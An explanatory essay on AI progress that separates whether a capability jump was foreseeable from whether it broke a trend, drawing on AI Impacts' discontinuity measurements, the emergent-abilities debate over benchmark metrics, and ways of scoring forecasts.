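# Foreseeability and discontinuity in AI progress: whether a capability jump was predictable, and whether it broke the trend

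## Two questions to ask about a jump in AI capability

Researchers follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with capability metrics, which are numbers tracked over time as a stand-in for what AI systems can do. Examples include a chess program's rating, a language model's score on a set of exam questions, and an index that combines dozens of such scores. A trend is a curve fitted to a metric's past values and extended forward. Most new systems score near the trend, but occasionally one scores far above it. That departure is a discontinuity.

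A sudden improvement raises two separate questions, whether people could have seen it coming and whether it broke the trend. The first depends on what people knew, or could have worked out, beforehand, and the second on where the new result falls relative to the curve of earlier results. People tend to merge the two in conversation, treating "nobody predicted this" and "this is off the chart" as the same remark.

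Much of the interest in both questions comes from the debate about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. The entry *AI Takeoff* on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of this debate, says takeoff ends when AI systems are powerful enough to determine what becomes of civilization. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, from takeoff, which concerns what happens after that. People who expect progress to break from a known curve usually expect less time to prepare than people who expect it to stay on one.

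Both questions also apply to existing systems, such as reasoning models. Developers train these language models to write out long chains of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results. A reasoning model can benefit from extra computation while it answers, as well as from the computation used to train it.

### Four combinations

Since each question can take a yes or a no, an advance can fall into any of four boxes.

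| | On the trend | Off the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable | Steady gains in computer processing power | The atomic bomb, which physicists discussed for years before the first test |
| Hard to foresee | An imagined AI whose ability triples every year, unnoticed until it matters | AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |

These are common readings, and some are open to dispute. AlphaGo's classification in particular depends on which earlier Go programs we compare it with and whose expectations we consider.

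The surprise that stays on the trend needs the most explanation. The imagined AI in that box comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), which recounts an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff. Yudkowsky argues that progress can look gradual in retrospect, once someone has found the right thing to plot, without looking gradual to the people living through it. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while outsiders can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about a better benchmark result. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. An analyst who later recovers the IQ figures and plots them on a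 logarithmic scale will find a straight line, because the IQ tripled every year, but almost everyone alive at the time will remember a shock.

### How the questions became entangled

Part of the trouble is that the writers who first argued over whether takeoff would be slow or fast meant different things by those words. Matthew Barnett collected the competing usages in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the terms by clock time: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the fastest economic change in history, and it could run its course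 within what Bostrom calls a moderate one. Christiano cared about the shape of the curve, specifically whether a less extreme phase would come before the extreme one.

"Continuous" seemed a better word for that. The research group AI Impacts had already defined its opposite. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) counts an advance as a discontinuity when it raises some metric well above what extrapolating past progress would predict, and gives the size of the jump in years of earlier progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with a human breadth of ability.) Barnett reversed this definition in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), defining a continuous takeoff as one in which the development of powerful AI follows a path "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress".

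The word "expected" here could mean the value you get by extending the curve, whether or not anyone has done so. It could also mean what people actually anticipated, in which case the definition needs to specify who "we" are and what we knew. Barnett seems to have intended the first meaning, but a reader who takes the phrase at face value will think that a takeoff is continuous if people expect it and discontinuous if they don't. Barnett then adds that at no point does a single project lunge far ahead of all the others. This is a separate claim, about how evenly capability is spread across projects, because a whole field could speed up together and break its old trend without any project pulling ahead.

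Barnett's own example of continuous progress is generative adversarial networks (GANs), image generators that learn by competing against a second network that tries to tell their output from real pictures. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white images of faces. By late 2018 the faces were nearly photographic. Each paper in between improved a little on the one before and used more computation. The example supports Barnett's point that continuous progress can be fast. It also shows that the same progress can surprise one person and not another. A researcher who read every paper had little reason to be surprised in 2018, while someone who saw only the first and last images had plenty.

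Later writing often relies on the idea of expectation without doing the arithmetic. CeSIA distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, then suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of "surprise". The same chapter uses nuclear weapons as its historical example of a discontinuous jump. This example fits that description poorly, because the physicists who worked towards the bomb were not surprised that such a weapon was possible. Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) similarly describes the discontinuous view of AI as a world with no "fire alarms", meaning signals that would tell people the danger was close.

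Two years earlier, Aryeh Englander had separated these questions more clearly in *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* (2020). Englander used "discontinuous" only for a sharp departure from the earlier curve, with separate terms for a steep curve and for a short stretch of clock time, and asked separately whether people would see advanced AI coming. Smooth progress would not necessarily give people more warning than a sudden jump. A jump might itself alert them, though perhaps too late to help, while slow, smooth progress might let them get so used to each change that they miss the cumulative effect.

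People kept arguing over the word "slow" because newcomers took it to mean "far off", and by 2024 some of those involved were listing smoothness and predictability as separate properties of a takeoff. On this account, progress is smooth if it comes from many small innovations or from steady increases in scale, and jumpy if it comes mostly from a few large innovations. Smooth progress may still not follow a very predictable trend, because the rate at which people innovate or scale up can vary a great deal.

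### Why the answers can differ

Whether a capability jump counts as a discontinuity depends on the metric and the fitted curve. Whether it was foreseeable depends on the observer, the information they had, and the lead time, which is how far ahead of the event they had to predict it. These factors don't overlap, so it should be possible to change either answer without changing the other.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark has been rising by 5 points a year and now stands at 50, while the computation used to train the best model has tripled each year. A laboratory then spends a year building a model with 81 times the computation of the last one, and it scores 70. Extending the earlier trend by a year gives 55, so the new model is 15 points above the trend, which equals three years of progress at the earlier rate.

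How predictable the jump was depends on the observer, though the graph is the same for everyone. The laboratory's engineers knew the plan a year ahead and could have predicted a score near 70. An analyst who follows orders for computer chips might have guessed it a few months ahead. A newspaper reader could not have predicted it before the day of release. If the laboratory had published its plan, the reader could have known too, but the model's score would still have been three years ahead of the trend.

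The break also disappears if the graph's horizontal axis shows training computation instead of the date, even though the observers know no more than before. Each tripling of computation had previously added 5 points. A factor of 81 is four triplings, so the extended trend line gives 50 + 4 × 5 = 70, which is exactly the model's score.

Whether progress looks discontinuous can depend on the timescale. In the debate that Alexander recounts, Christiano cites chess engines as a technology that improved gradually. AI Impacts, using a Swedish list of chess computer ratings, identifies a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a bit over five years of previous progress. These descriptions are compatible because a five-year step is obvious next to the surrounding years but much less so on a plot that covers several decades. Neither description shows whether a chess programmer could have foreseen the step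 in 2006.

The mathematics of curves points the same way. Take the logistic curve, a common model for technologies that start slowly, surge and then level off:

f(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, t₀ the date of the midpoint and k the growth rate. The curve is perfectly smooth. Long before the midpoint, though, it is almost indistinguishable from the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)), and data from that early stretch fix k but cannot separate the ceiling from the date. A curve with ten times the ceiling and a suitably later midpoint fits the same points about equally well. Two observers can agree on every past measurement and differ tenfold on where things will end. A staircase that rises one step every January has the opposite character. To a mathematician it is discontinuous, and a child can say when the next step is due. (In the sense that matters for AI trends the staircase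 contains no discontinuity, because each step falls just where the pattern of earlier steps would put it.)

### Whether a trend is already a forecast

A critic can object that this separation is artificial, because extending a curve to next year means predicting next year's value. If the curve was the best prediction available, nobody had good reason to expect a system that landed far above it. In that case, a discontinuity is just an unforeseeable jump whose size has been measured.

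The objection is correct for an observer who can only extend the curve, because every break will surprise them. But there are other ways to forecast. Extrapolation uses the past values of a single metric and ignores everything else an observer might know, such as what a laboratory is building or what a physical theory implies about a reaction that no one has yet set off. In a 2020 post, Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so extrapolating from the earlier century would have given the wrong answer "if one did not foresee the industrial revolution". With that condition, Barnett concedes, perhaps unintentionally, that someone could have foreseen it without relying on the curve.

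Conversely, the fact that a trend held does not show that anyone could have known it would. Many trends change course, so an observer who extends one needs a reason to think it will continue. As Barnett also points out, the result depends on the reference class, meaning the past developments one treats as precedent. An observer can pick a class that happens to give the right answer without having good grounds for picking it.

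It seems better to keep the narrow meaning of "trend", so that an analyst can measure a discontinuity from a series of past values, and to ask separately what each observer could have predicted. If "trend" meant the best forecast from all available information, the objection would hold, but only because the two questions would be the same by definition. Whether a model was a discontinuity would then depend on the observer. In the invented case above, the same model would fit the engineers' trend and break the newspaper reader's.

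The objection still has some force in practice. AI Impacts openly relies on judgment to decide how to extrapolate, and an analyst who already expects rapid progress may prefer the steeper of two plausible curves, so expectations can affect the measurement. Most people also usually extrapolate when they think about technology. A large break in a familiar trend is therefore fair evidence that most people were surprised, but much weaker evidence that the surprise was unavoidable.

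## What counts as a break in a trend

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of earlier progress. It worked out the details of this measure while searching history for sudden leaps in technology, to help judge whether AI might make one too. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 21 subjects, including cotton gins, bridges and particle accelerators.

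### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers start by choosing a metric, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and collecting its past records. For each new record, they settle on the rate at which the metric had been improving. Dividing the latest gain by that rate gives the number of years the gain would have taken at the old pace. They then subtract the years that actually passed. For a metric that rises in a straight line, this gives

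D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

where y₀ is the previous record, set at date t₀, y₁ is the new record, set at date t₁, r is the earlier rate per year, and D is the size of the discontinuity in years. AI Impacts' own example is a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600. Five years later a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have gone by, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

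For an exponential trend the analyst counts doublings. If T is the usual doubling time, then

D = T × log₂(y₁ / y₀) − (t₁ − t₀)

Suppose a metric doubles every seven months, and a new system quadruples it in four months. Quadrupling takes two doublings, or 14 months at the usual pace, so the system is ten months ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that, because elapsed time is subtracted, a metric could stand still for a century and then make all of the expected progress at once without this counting as a discontinuity. The new record would lie exactly on the old trend, however abrupt the jump seemed to people at the time.

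To calculate the earlier rate of progress, AI Impacts assumes a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. It takes the average rate between the first and last points of the chosen period. After one jump the researchers keep the old rate, but after a second they usually start a new, faster trend.

The researchers also exclude records with fewer than two earlier points for comparison. They don't count a metric's first step up from zero, as when a factory builds the first scooter of a given brand, because the earlier rate of progress was zero and any increase would count as infinitely many years of progress. They also exclude metrics that someone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one street around the time a household there discovered the cheapest shop.

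### How often breaks occur

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equals at least 100. In 38 trends, it found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. The 88 came from 63 events, since one event can break several trends at once. Eighteen trends had none.

AI Impacts says that many of its 88 discontinuities are ahead of the best-guess trend but unsurprising, because the data should have left a lot of uncertainty about the trend. If a metric's history is sparse or erratic, several quite different curves fit it about equally well, and the next point is likely to miss whichever one the analyst picked. For example, the count of books produced in western Europe has one value every fifty or a hundred years, and a series that noisy will sometimes be a century's worth of progress ahead of any curve.

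One of the researchers therefore judged, for each discontinuity, whether the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside its plausible continuations. AI Impacts calls the discontinuities that passed this test "robust". Only 20 of the 88 passed, and 14 of those were also large.

Ten events produced all the large robust discontinuities. The list by Grace (2020), one of the investigators, includes the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and the first nuclear weapons.

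Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The researchers went looking for jumps, so these figures shouldn't be read as the odds for technology in general. They asked for suggestions on social media, offered a bounty for good ones and searched for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends break. The bound is loose partly because the researchers examined some trends only over short periods and may have missed breaks outside them.

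### Short records and flexible curves

The best-known candidate for a break in AI is AlexNet, a neural network that entered the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. It mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every other entry from 2010 to 2012 mislabelled at least 25%. Yet AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

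By a rough calculation, AlexNet was two years ahead of the earlier trend in ImageNet error rates. The lowest error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. If the best entry in 2011 was a little above 25%, the earlier rate of improvement was about 3 percentage points a year. AlexNet improved on that entry by about 9 points in one year, which would have taken about three years at the earlier rate.

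This result is very weak evidence, because the contest had run only twice before and the trend is based on a single year-to-year change. The normal pace could have been 1 point a year, with 2011 a lucky year, which would put AlexNet eight years ahead, or it could have been 5 points a year, which would put AlexNet less than one year ahead.

A ten-year discontinuity was impossible on this scale, because at 3 points a year, a program that labelled every image correctly would have been only about seven years ahead of the trend. (AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate, which have no such ceiling, and again found a discontinuity of less than ten years.) The test had low statistical power, meaning that it was likely to miss a real break, so the finding is weak evidence that image recognition was progressing smoothly. The ten-year threshold is also high for a young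 field, and the 2007 jump in chess ratings falls below it too.

Longer records help, but they leave the choice of curve open. AI Impacts has figures for the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships from 1637 to 1876. If we expect linear or exponential growth, the ships' tonnage shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years, and their displacement shows six. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) also describes a hyperbolic curve on which neither measure has any. A hyperbola has the form

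y(t) = a / (T − t)

where a is a constant and T is a date at which the curve shoots up to infinity. For the warships, T falls in the late 1860s.

The choice matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship of 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in warship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. Grace notes that it could hardly have been further ahead of the hyperbola. That curve reaches every size, however large, before date T, so no ship launched in 1858 could be ahead by much more than the time left until the late 1860s.

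Neither curve is clearly correct. The hyperbola fits the warships better, but it implies ships of unlimited size by about 1870, and some forty years passed before anyone built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. An analyst who chooses the curve or the metric after the event can often make a break appear or disappear, so it helps to ask which curve a shipbuilder would have drawn in 1857.

### How a metric can create a jump

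Converting a jump into years removes the metric's units, but it still assumes that equal steps on the metric represent equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI meets this condition. A small step in a benchmark score can correspond to a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

The standard example is exact-match scoring, which gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. Suppose the answers are 30 tokens long and the best model's accuracy per token rises by 2 percentage points a year.

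| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per token | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Answers entirely right | 4% | 8% | 16% | 29% | 55% |

Per-token accuracy stays on trend throughout. The share of fully correct answers rises by about 8 points a year up to year 4, then by 25 points in year 5. On a linear trend, that is three years of progress in one, which puts the year-5 model two years ahead. On an exponential trend, the same rise is not unusual, because the share had been nearly doubling every year and does so again in year 5.

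### The dispute over emergent abilities

This arithmetic became central to a dispute about language models in the early 2020s. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei and colleagues, defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Jumps in this sense are measured against model size or training compute rather than date. The definition combines the questions of discontinuity and predictability, since it covers only abilities that appear abruptly and that extrapolation would have missed.

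Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. They tested models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance on the longer answers rose sharply with model size when they scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when they scored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens.

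Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks on which other researchers had reported emergent abilities. More than 92% of the reported cases used either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a model 1 if it assigns the highest probability to the right option and 0 otherwise.

Small tests made the problem worse. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get a 30-token answer entirely right about once in 800 tries. On a test of 100 questions, it will most likely score zero and appear to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested models on more arithmetic questions, even the smallest models performed above chance.

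Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. That check is weaker than it looks, because a metric can give partial credit and still have an uneven scale. Schaeffer and colleagues count one widely used partial-credit metric among those that distort results.

Du and colleagues gave a stronger reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They compared exam scores with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. Scores improved markedly only once the loss fell below a certain point. The same turning point appeared when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the correct answer, or with the Brier score, a continuous measure of error that Schaeffer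 and colleagues had themselves used.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further complication with multiple-choice tests. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 scores a point if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.5. To predict a larger model's score, a forecaster has to know how probability will shift among the wrong options as well as how much the right one will gain.

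Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one task, the models had to add numbers longer than any they had seen in training. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that had learned to do this and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

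Scaling studies usually plot one run per size, so their curves jump whenever a successful run follows a failed one. Successful and failed runs still formed distinct groups when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so scoring thresholds could not fully explain the split. They found the same split when they partly reset a small version of Qwen2.5, an existing language model, and trained it further from 80 different random starts. Some models never learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format and scored close to zero, while others scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. A version three times the size reliably reached about 25%.

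On this account, an individual model can make a real jump even though the chance of a jump changes smoothly with model size. A forecaster might estimate that chance well and still not know whether the next model will succeed. But in the addition results, successful runs appeared abruptly, even across hundreds of runs, once models reached three layers or a certain minimum width. These thresholds were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

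Other researchers have found that scaling is often irregular even without a dramatic jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data relating pretraining loss to performance on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation, a straight line fitted the data closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Two reviews, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), conclude that better metrics remove some of the irregularities but not all of them. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a steep graph is not enough to support a claim of emergence. The claim is stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, and if researchers can find a mechanism inside the model that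 accounts for it.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail metric but smooth on a finer one. AI Impacts' definition avoids this difficulty because it applies to one metric at a time. Which metric matters depends on what people want to know. Per-token accuracy is probably the better guide for forecasting the next model, but the rise from 4% to 55% is a real change in what the model is good for if someone needs an entire calculation to be correct.

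### Level jumps and slope changes

A trend can break in two ways. A level jump is a one-off rise, after which the old rate resumes. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. The research group Epoch AI has looked for slope changes in recent benchmark scores.

AI Impacts' formula is good at finding jumps in level but can miss changes in slope. Suppose a metric has risen by 2 units a year for decades and then begins to rise by 4. Each annual record is then one year ahead of the old trend (4/2 − 1 = 1), far below the ten-year threshold, yet after 20 years the metric is 20 years ahead. If records came only every 15 years, the first one after the change would show a gain of 60 units and a discontinuity of 15 years (60/2 − 15 = 15). Whether the formula finds a break can therefore depend on how often the metric is measured.

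The rate of improvement in land speed records went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. But the new records came so close together that AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it treated the whole history as one linear trend.

The two kinds of break often occur together. Grace finds a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until 1987, when a new compound put it 140 years ahead of the trend. It then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace calls the overall pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, although progress did not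 speed up after the *Great Eastern*.

Christiano and a critic debated online which kind of break new ideas tend to cause. The critic distinguished incremental improvements from what they called qualitatively new ideas, and expected new ideas to change a trend's slope more than its level. Turning a new idea into a working product takes a lot of detailed work, so the first version is often only slightly better than the best existing technology. Progress would therefore look gradual at almost every moment, but extrapolating the old trend past the arrival of a new idea would give poor predictions.

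Christiano replied that a new technology usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. In a small field, it may get no attention until it takes the lead. In a large field, people tend to notice it and invest in it well before then, so an observer can follow the continuous curves of both technologies and estimate when they will cross. His examples included solar power, digital computers and deep learning.

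These two accounts are compatible. Let a(t) be the performance of the old technology and b(t) that of the new one. The best performance available is then

M(t) = max(a(t), b(t))

Suppose the old technology stands at 100 and gains 2 a year, while the new one stands at 40 and gains 10. The gap of 60 closes by 8 a year, so the curves cross after seven and a half years. The record, meaning the higher of the two levels, does not jump at the crossing, but its slope rises from 2 to 10. An analyst who tracks only the record will see progress speed up fivefold without warning, while one who also tracks the new technology can predict the date years ahead.

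Whether a new technology appears to break the trend therefore depends largely on whether anyone measures it while it still lags behind the existing one. Christiano allowed for one exception, a large private project that works for years before announcing anything, so that outsiders see a jump where its staff saw gradual progress, but he thought such cases were becoming rarer. The critic pointed out that an AI technology might become dangerous in the laboratory before it was mature enough to sell. The critic also accepted that a wholly new approach was unlikely to appear in the next year, but would not be very surprised to see one within ten.

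Another participant doubted that new ideas usually change the slope of a trend. Moore's law, the long-running exponential increase in the number of transistors on a chip, may consist of many separate ideas, each of which reached its limits before another replaced it. On that view, new ideas keep an exponential trend going. The participants did not settle how often a new idea changes the slope instead.

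Crossing curves can also produce a level jump if some other requirement keeps the new technology out of the record. Grace suggests that this happened with travel across the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liners in 1909, but early aeroplanes could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the following years, and when one first crossed the Atlantic without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Years of gradual improvement therefore appeared in the record all at once, and AI Impacts measures the resulting jump in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean at 351 years.

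## What counts as having foreseen an advance

AI Impacts could measure the 1919 jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings from a list of past records, but the list doesn't show whether an aircraft designer in 1915 expected the jump, or should have. To find out, a historian would have to read what designers wrote before the flight and work out what they had reason to believe.

### Foreseen and foreseeable

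Someone has foreseen an advance if they predicted it in terms specific enough to check. An advance is foreseeable if a competent observer could have inferred it from the information available at the time, whether or not anyone did.

An advance can be foreseeable without anyone foreseeing it, for instance when the evidence is scattered across three fields whose researchers don't read each other's journals. An unforeseeable advance can also count as foreseen, if the word means only that someone stated the result in advance. A columnist could pick a benchmark score at random and turn out to be right, although nobody could have inferred it. The definition needs further conditions to exclude such lucky guesses.

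"Foreseen" and "foreseeable" are vague unless we specify by whom, from what information and how far ahead. "Foreseeable" refers to a hypothetical observer, so we have to choose one. An advance might be foreseeable to someone who could read every laboratory's unpublished results but not to a specialist who knew only the published literature. Another might be foreseeable to both of them a year ahead but to neither ten years ahead.

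### Five grades of foresight

Forecasts also differ in how much they commit the forecaster to. Suppose that in March 2034 a robot trained on videos of people folding laundry folds twenty shirts in five minutes, when the previous record was an hour. An engineer had published a forecast in 2030, and each sentence of it committed the engineer to a different degree.

| Grade | The engineer's forecast | What would have proved it wrong |
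|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A robot could fold laundry as fast as a person. | Nothing, within any set period |
| Direction | Folding robots will get faster over the next few years. | No improvement |
| Mechanism | They will do it by learning from videos of people. | Progress by another route, such as hand-written rules |
| Size | One new robot will cut the record time at least tenfold. | Only smaller gains |
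| Date | That robot will appear by the end of 2034. | No such robot by January 2035 |

All five sentences came true, but they don't deserve equal credit. The first would also have been true if the robot had arrived in 2134. *Prediction versus Accommodation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) says Karl Popper objected to theories like this because their supporters could fit them to any outcome and so never risked being wrong. The second sentence was only a little riskier, since even a robot that needed 55 minutes would have satisfied it.

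Only the last two sentences together show that the engineer foresaw a break in the trend, because a twelvefold gain over forty years might fit the old trend exactly. Many people who say they foresaw a jump had predicted only its direction.

A forecaster can reach a later grade without the earlier ones. Someone who extends a curve may predict the size and date of an advance without understanding its mechanism, while a physicist who understands the mechanism may not know when the advance will come. Listing the grades a forecast reached is therefore more informative than giving it a single rank.

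### Conditions for giving credit

The engineer's forecast is weak evidence if it exists only in the engineer's memory. People misremember what they expected, and some lie about it. *State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus, 2013) discusses a scientist who falsely claims to have predicted a result, and quotes an earlier philosopher's view that such a lie resembles fabricating data. A dated record guards against both problems. A public record is better because readers can also find the forecasts that failed.

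The record should include a probability. In an online argument with Yudkowsky, Christiano complained that he didn't know what the phrase "wouldn't be especially surprised" meant. A person might use it for an event they thought was 5% or 40% likely, and the outcome can't show which estimate was better.

The reasons matter because they are our grounds for trusting the next forecast. If the engineer chose 2034 because it was a lucky number, the success gives us no reason to trust a forecast for 2040. The economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar point about scientific hypotheses. He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that without such a ground, proposing it first adds no support.

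Someone can foresee an advance even if some of their reasons are wrong, as long as the part of the reasoning that produced the prediction is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the astronomers Adams and Leverrier, who predicted the existence and position of Neptune partly from assumptions that turned out to be false. It would be odd to deny them credit for the planet, because they were right that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and their prediction came from that idea.

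Finally, we need to count failed forecasts. The same encyclopedia describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several strong correlations, but it tested so many pairs that some were likely to look strong by chance. Similarly, some of a forecaster's predictions may come true by chance, and a reader who sees only the successes can't tell how likely that was.

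### Measuring surprise

Given a probability, we can put a number on an observer's surprise. If the observer gave an event probability p before it happened, the surprise in bits is

S = −log₂ p

An event given a 50% chance carries 1 bit of surprise, one given 25% carries 2 bits, and one given 1% carries about 6.6 bits. Because the scale is logarithmic, the surprises of independent events add. If two independent events have chances of 1/4 and 1/8, the chance of both is 1/32, and the total surprise is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

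The number of bits depends on how finely we describe the event. Any particular sequence of 99 fair coin tosses carries 99 bits, but nobody is surprised to see one. A benchmark score of exactly 71.3% will look very surprising on this measure even if everyone expected a score above 70%. We therefore have to define the event before we see the result.

The logarithmic score uses the same formula to grade forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the forecaster's penalty is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the probability they gave to the event, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better on both measures.

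| Stated probability | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

Under either rule, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely and says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% worsens it to 0.25. On the logarithmic score, saying 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.88 bits, saying 50% gives 1 bit, and saying 100% risks an infinite penalty.

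The two rules differ most on rare events, which include most breaks in a trend. If one observer gives a break a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and the break happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.9998), but their logarithmic scores are 6.6 and 13.3 bits. The logarithmic score therefore shows more clearly which observer was less wrong. However, it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if the event then happens, and no later forecast can make up for that.

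Scoring also penalizes bold forecasts when the predicted breaks don't happen. Suppose Ann gives each of six possible breaks a 40% chance, Bob gives each of them 5%, and one of the six happens. Ann's penalty for that one is 3 bits smaller than Bob's, and if people remember only that one, she will seem to have foreseen it. But each of the five that didn't happen adds 0.74 bits to Ann's penalty and only 0.07 to Bob's. Over all six, Ann's total is 5.0 bits and Bob's is 4.7, so Bob did slightly better.

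### The lone prophet

After almost any surprising event, someone turns up who predicted it. Suppose 100 people publish forecasts, and each independently has a 2% chance of matching the event by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. One writer who makes 100 such predictions has the same chance of getting at least one right.

Specific forecasts are much harder to match by luck. If the forecasts are so vague that each has a 10% chance of seeming to match, a lucky prophet is practically certain. If each has only one chance in 10,000, because it has to get the mechanism, the size and the date right, the chance of any lucky match falls to about 1%. (People who read the same blogs make similar forecasts, so in practice 100 forecasters may be worth far fewer independent guesses.)

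A forecaster whose prediction matched the event may still have been lucky. Suppose exactly one of 100 forecasters has a real method, which gives a 50% chance of a match, while the other 99 each have the usual 2% chance. Before the event, the odds that a given forecaster has the method are 1 to 99. A match is 25 times as likely with the method as without it, so one match raises the odds to 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%. A second match of the same difficulty raises them to 625 to 99, or about 86%.

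A long run of successes can rule out luck in a way that one success can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme example from the philosopher Patrick Maher, in which someone correctly predicts 99 coin tosses. However unlikely it seemed beforehand that anyone could predict coin tosses, a reliable method is now easier to believe in than that much luck.

### Whether unscored foresight counts

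Few people who have written about advanced AI have a comparable run, or any scored forecasts. In the argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky claimed to have done better than the economist Robin Hanson in an earlier debate about takeoff, and named two other people who had made correct bold predictions. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had predicted that deep learning would work at all, and then that he could master Go. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had predicted that just stacking more layers would lead to the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 before the gains ran out.

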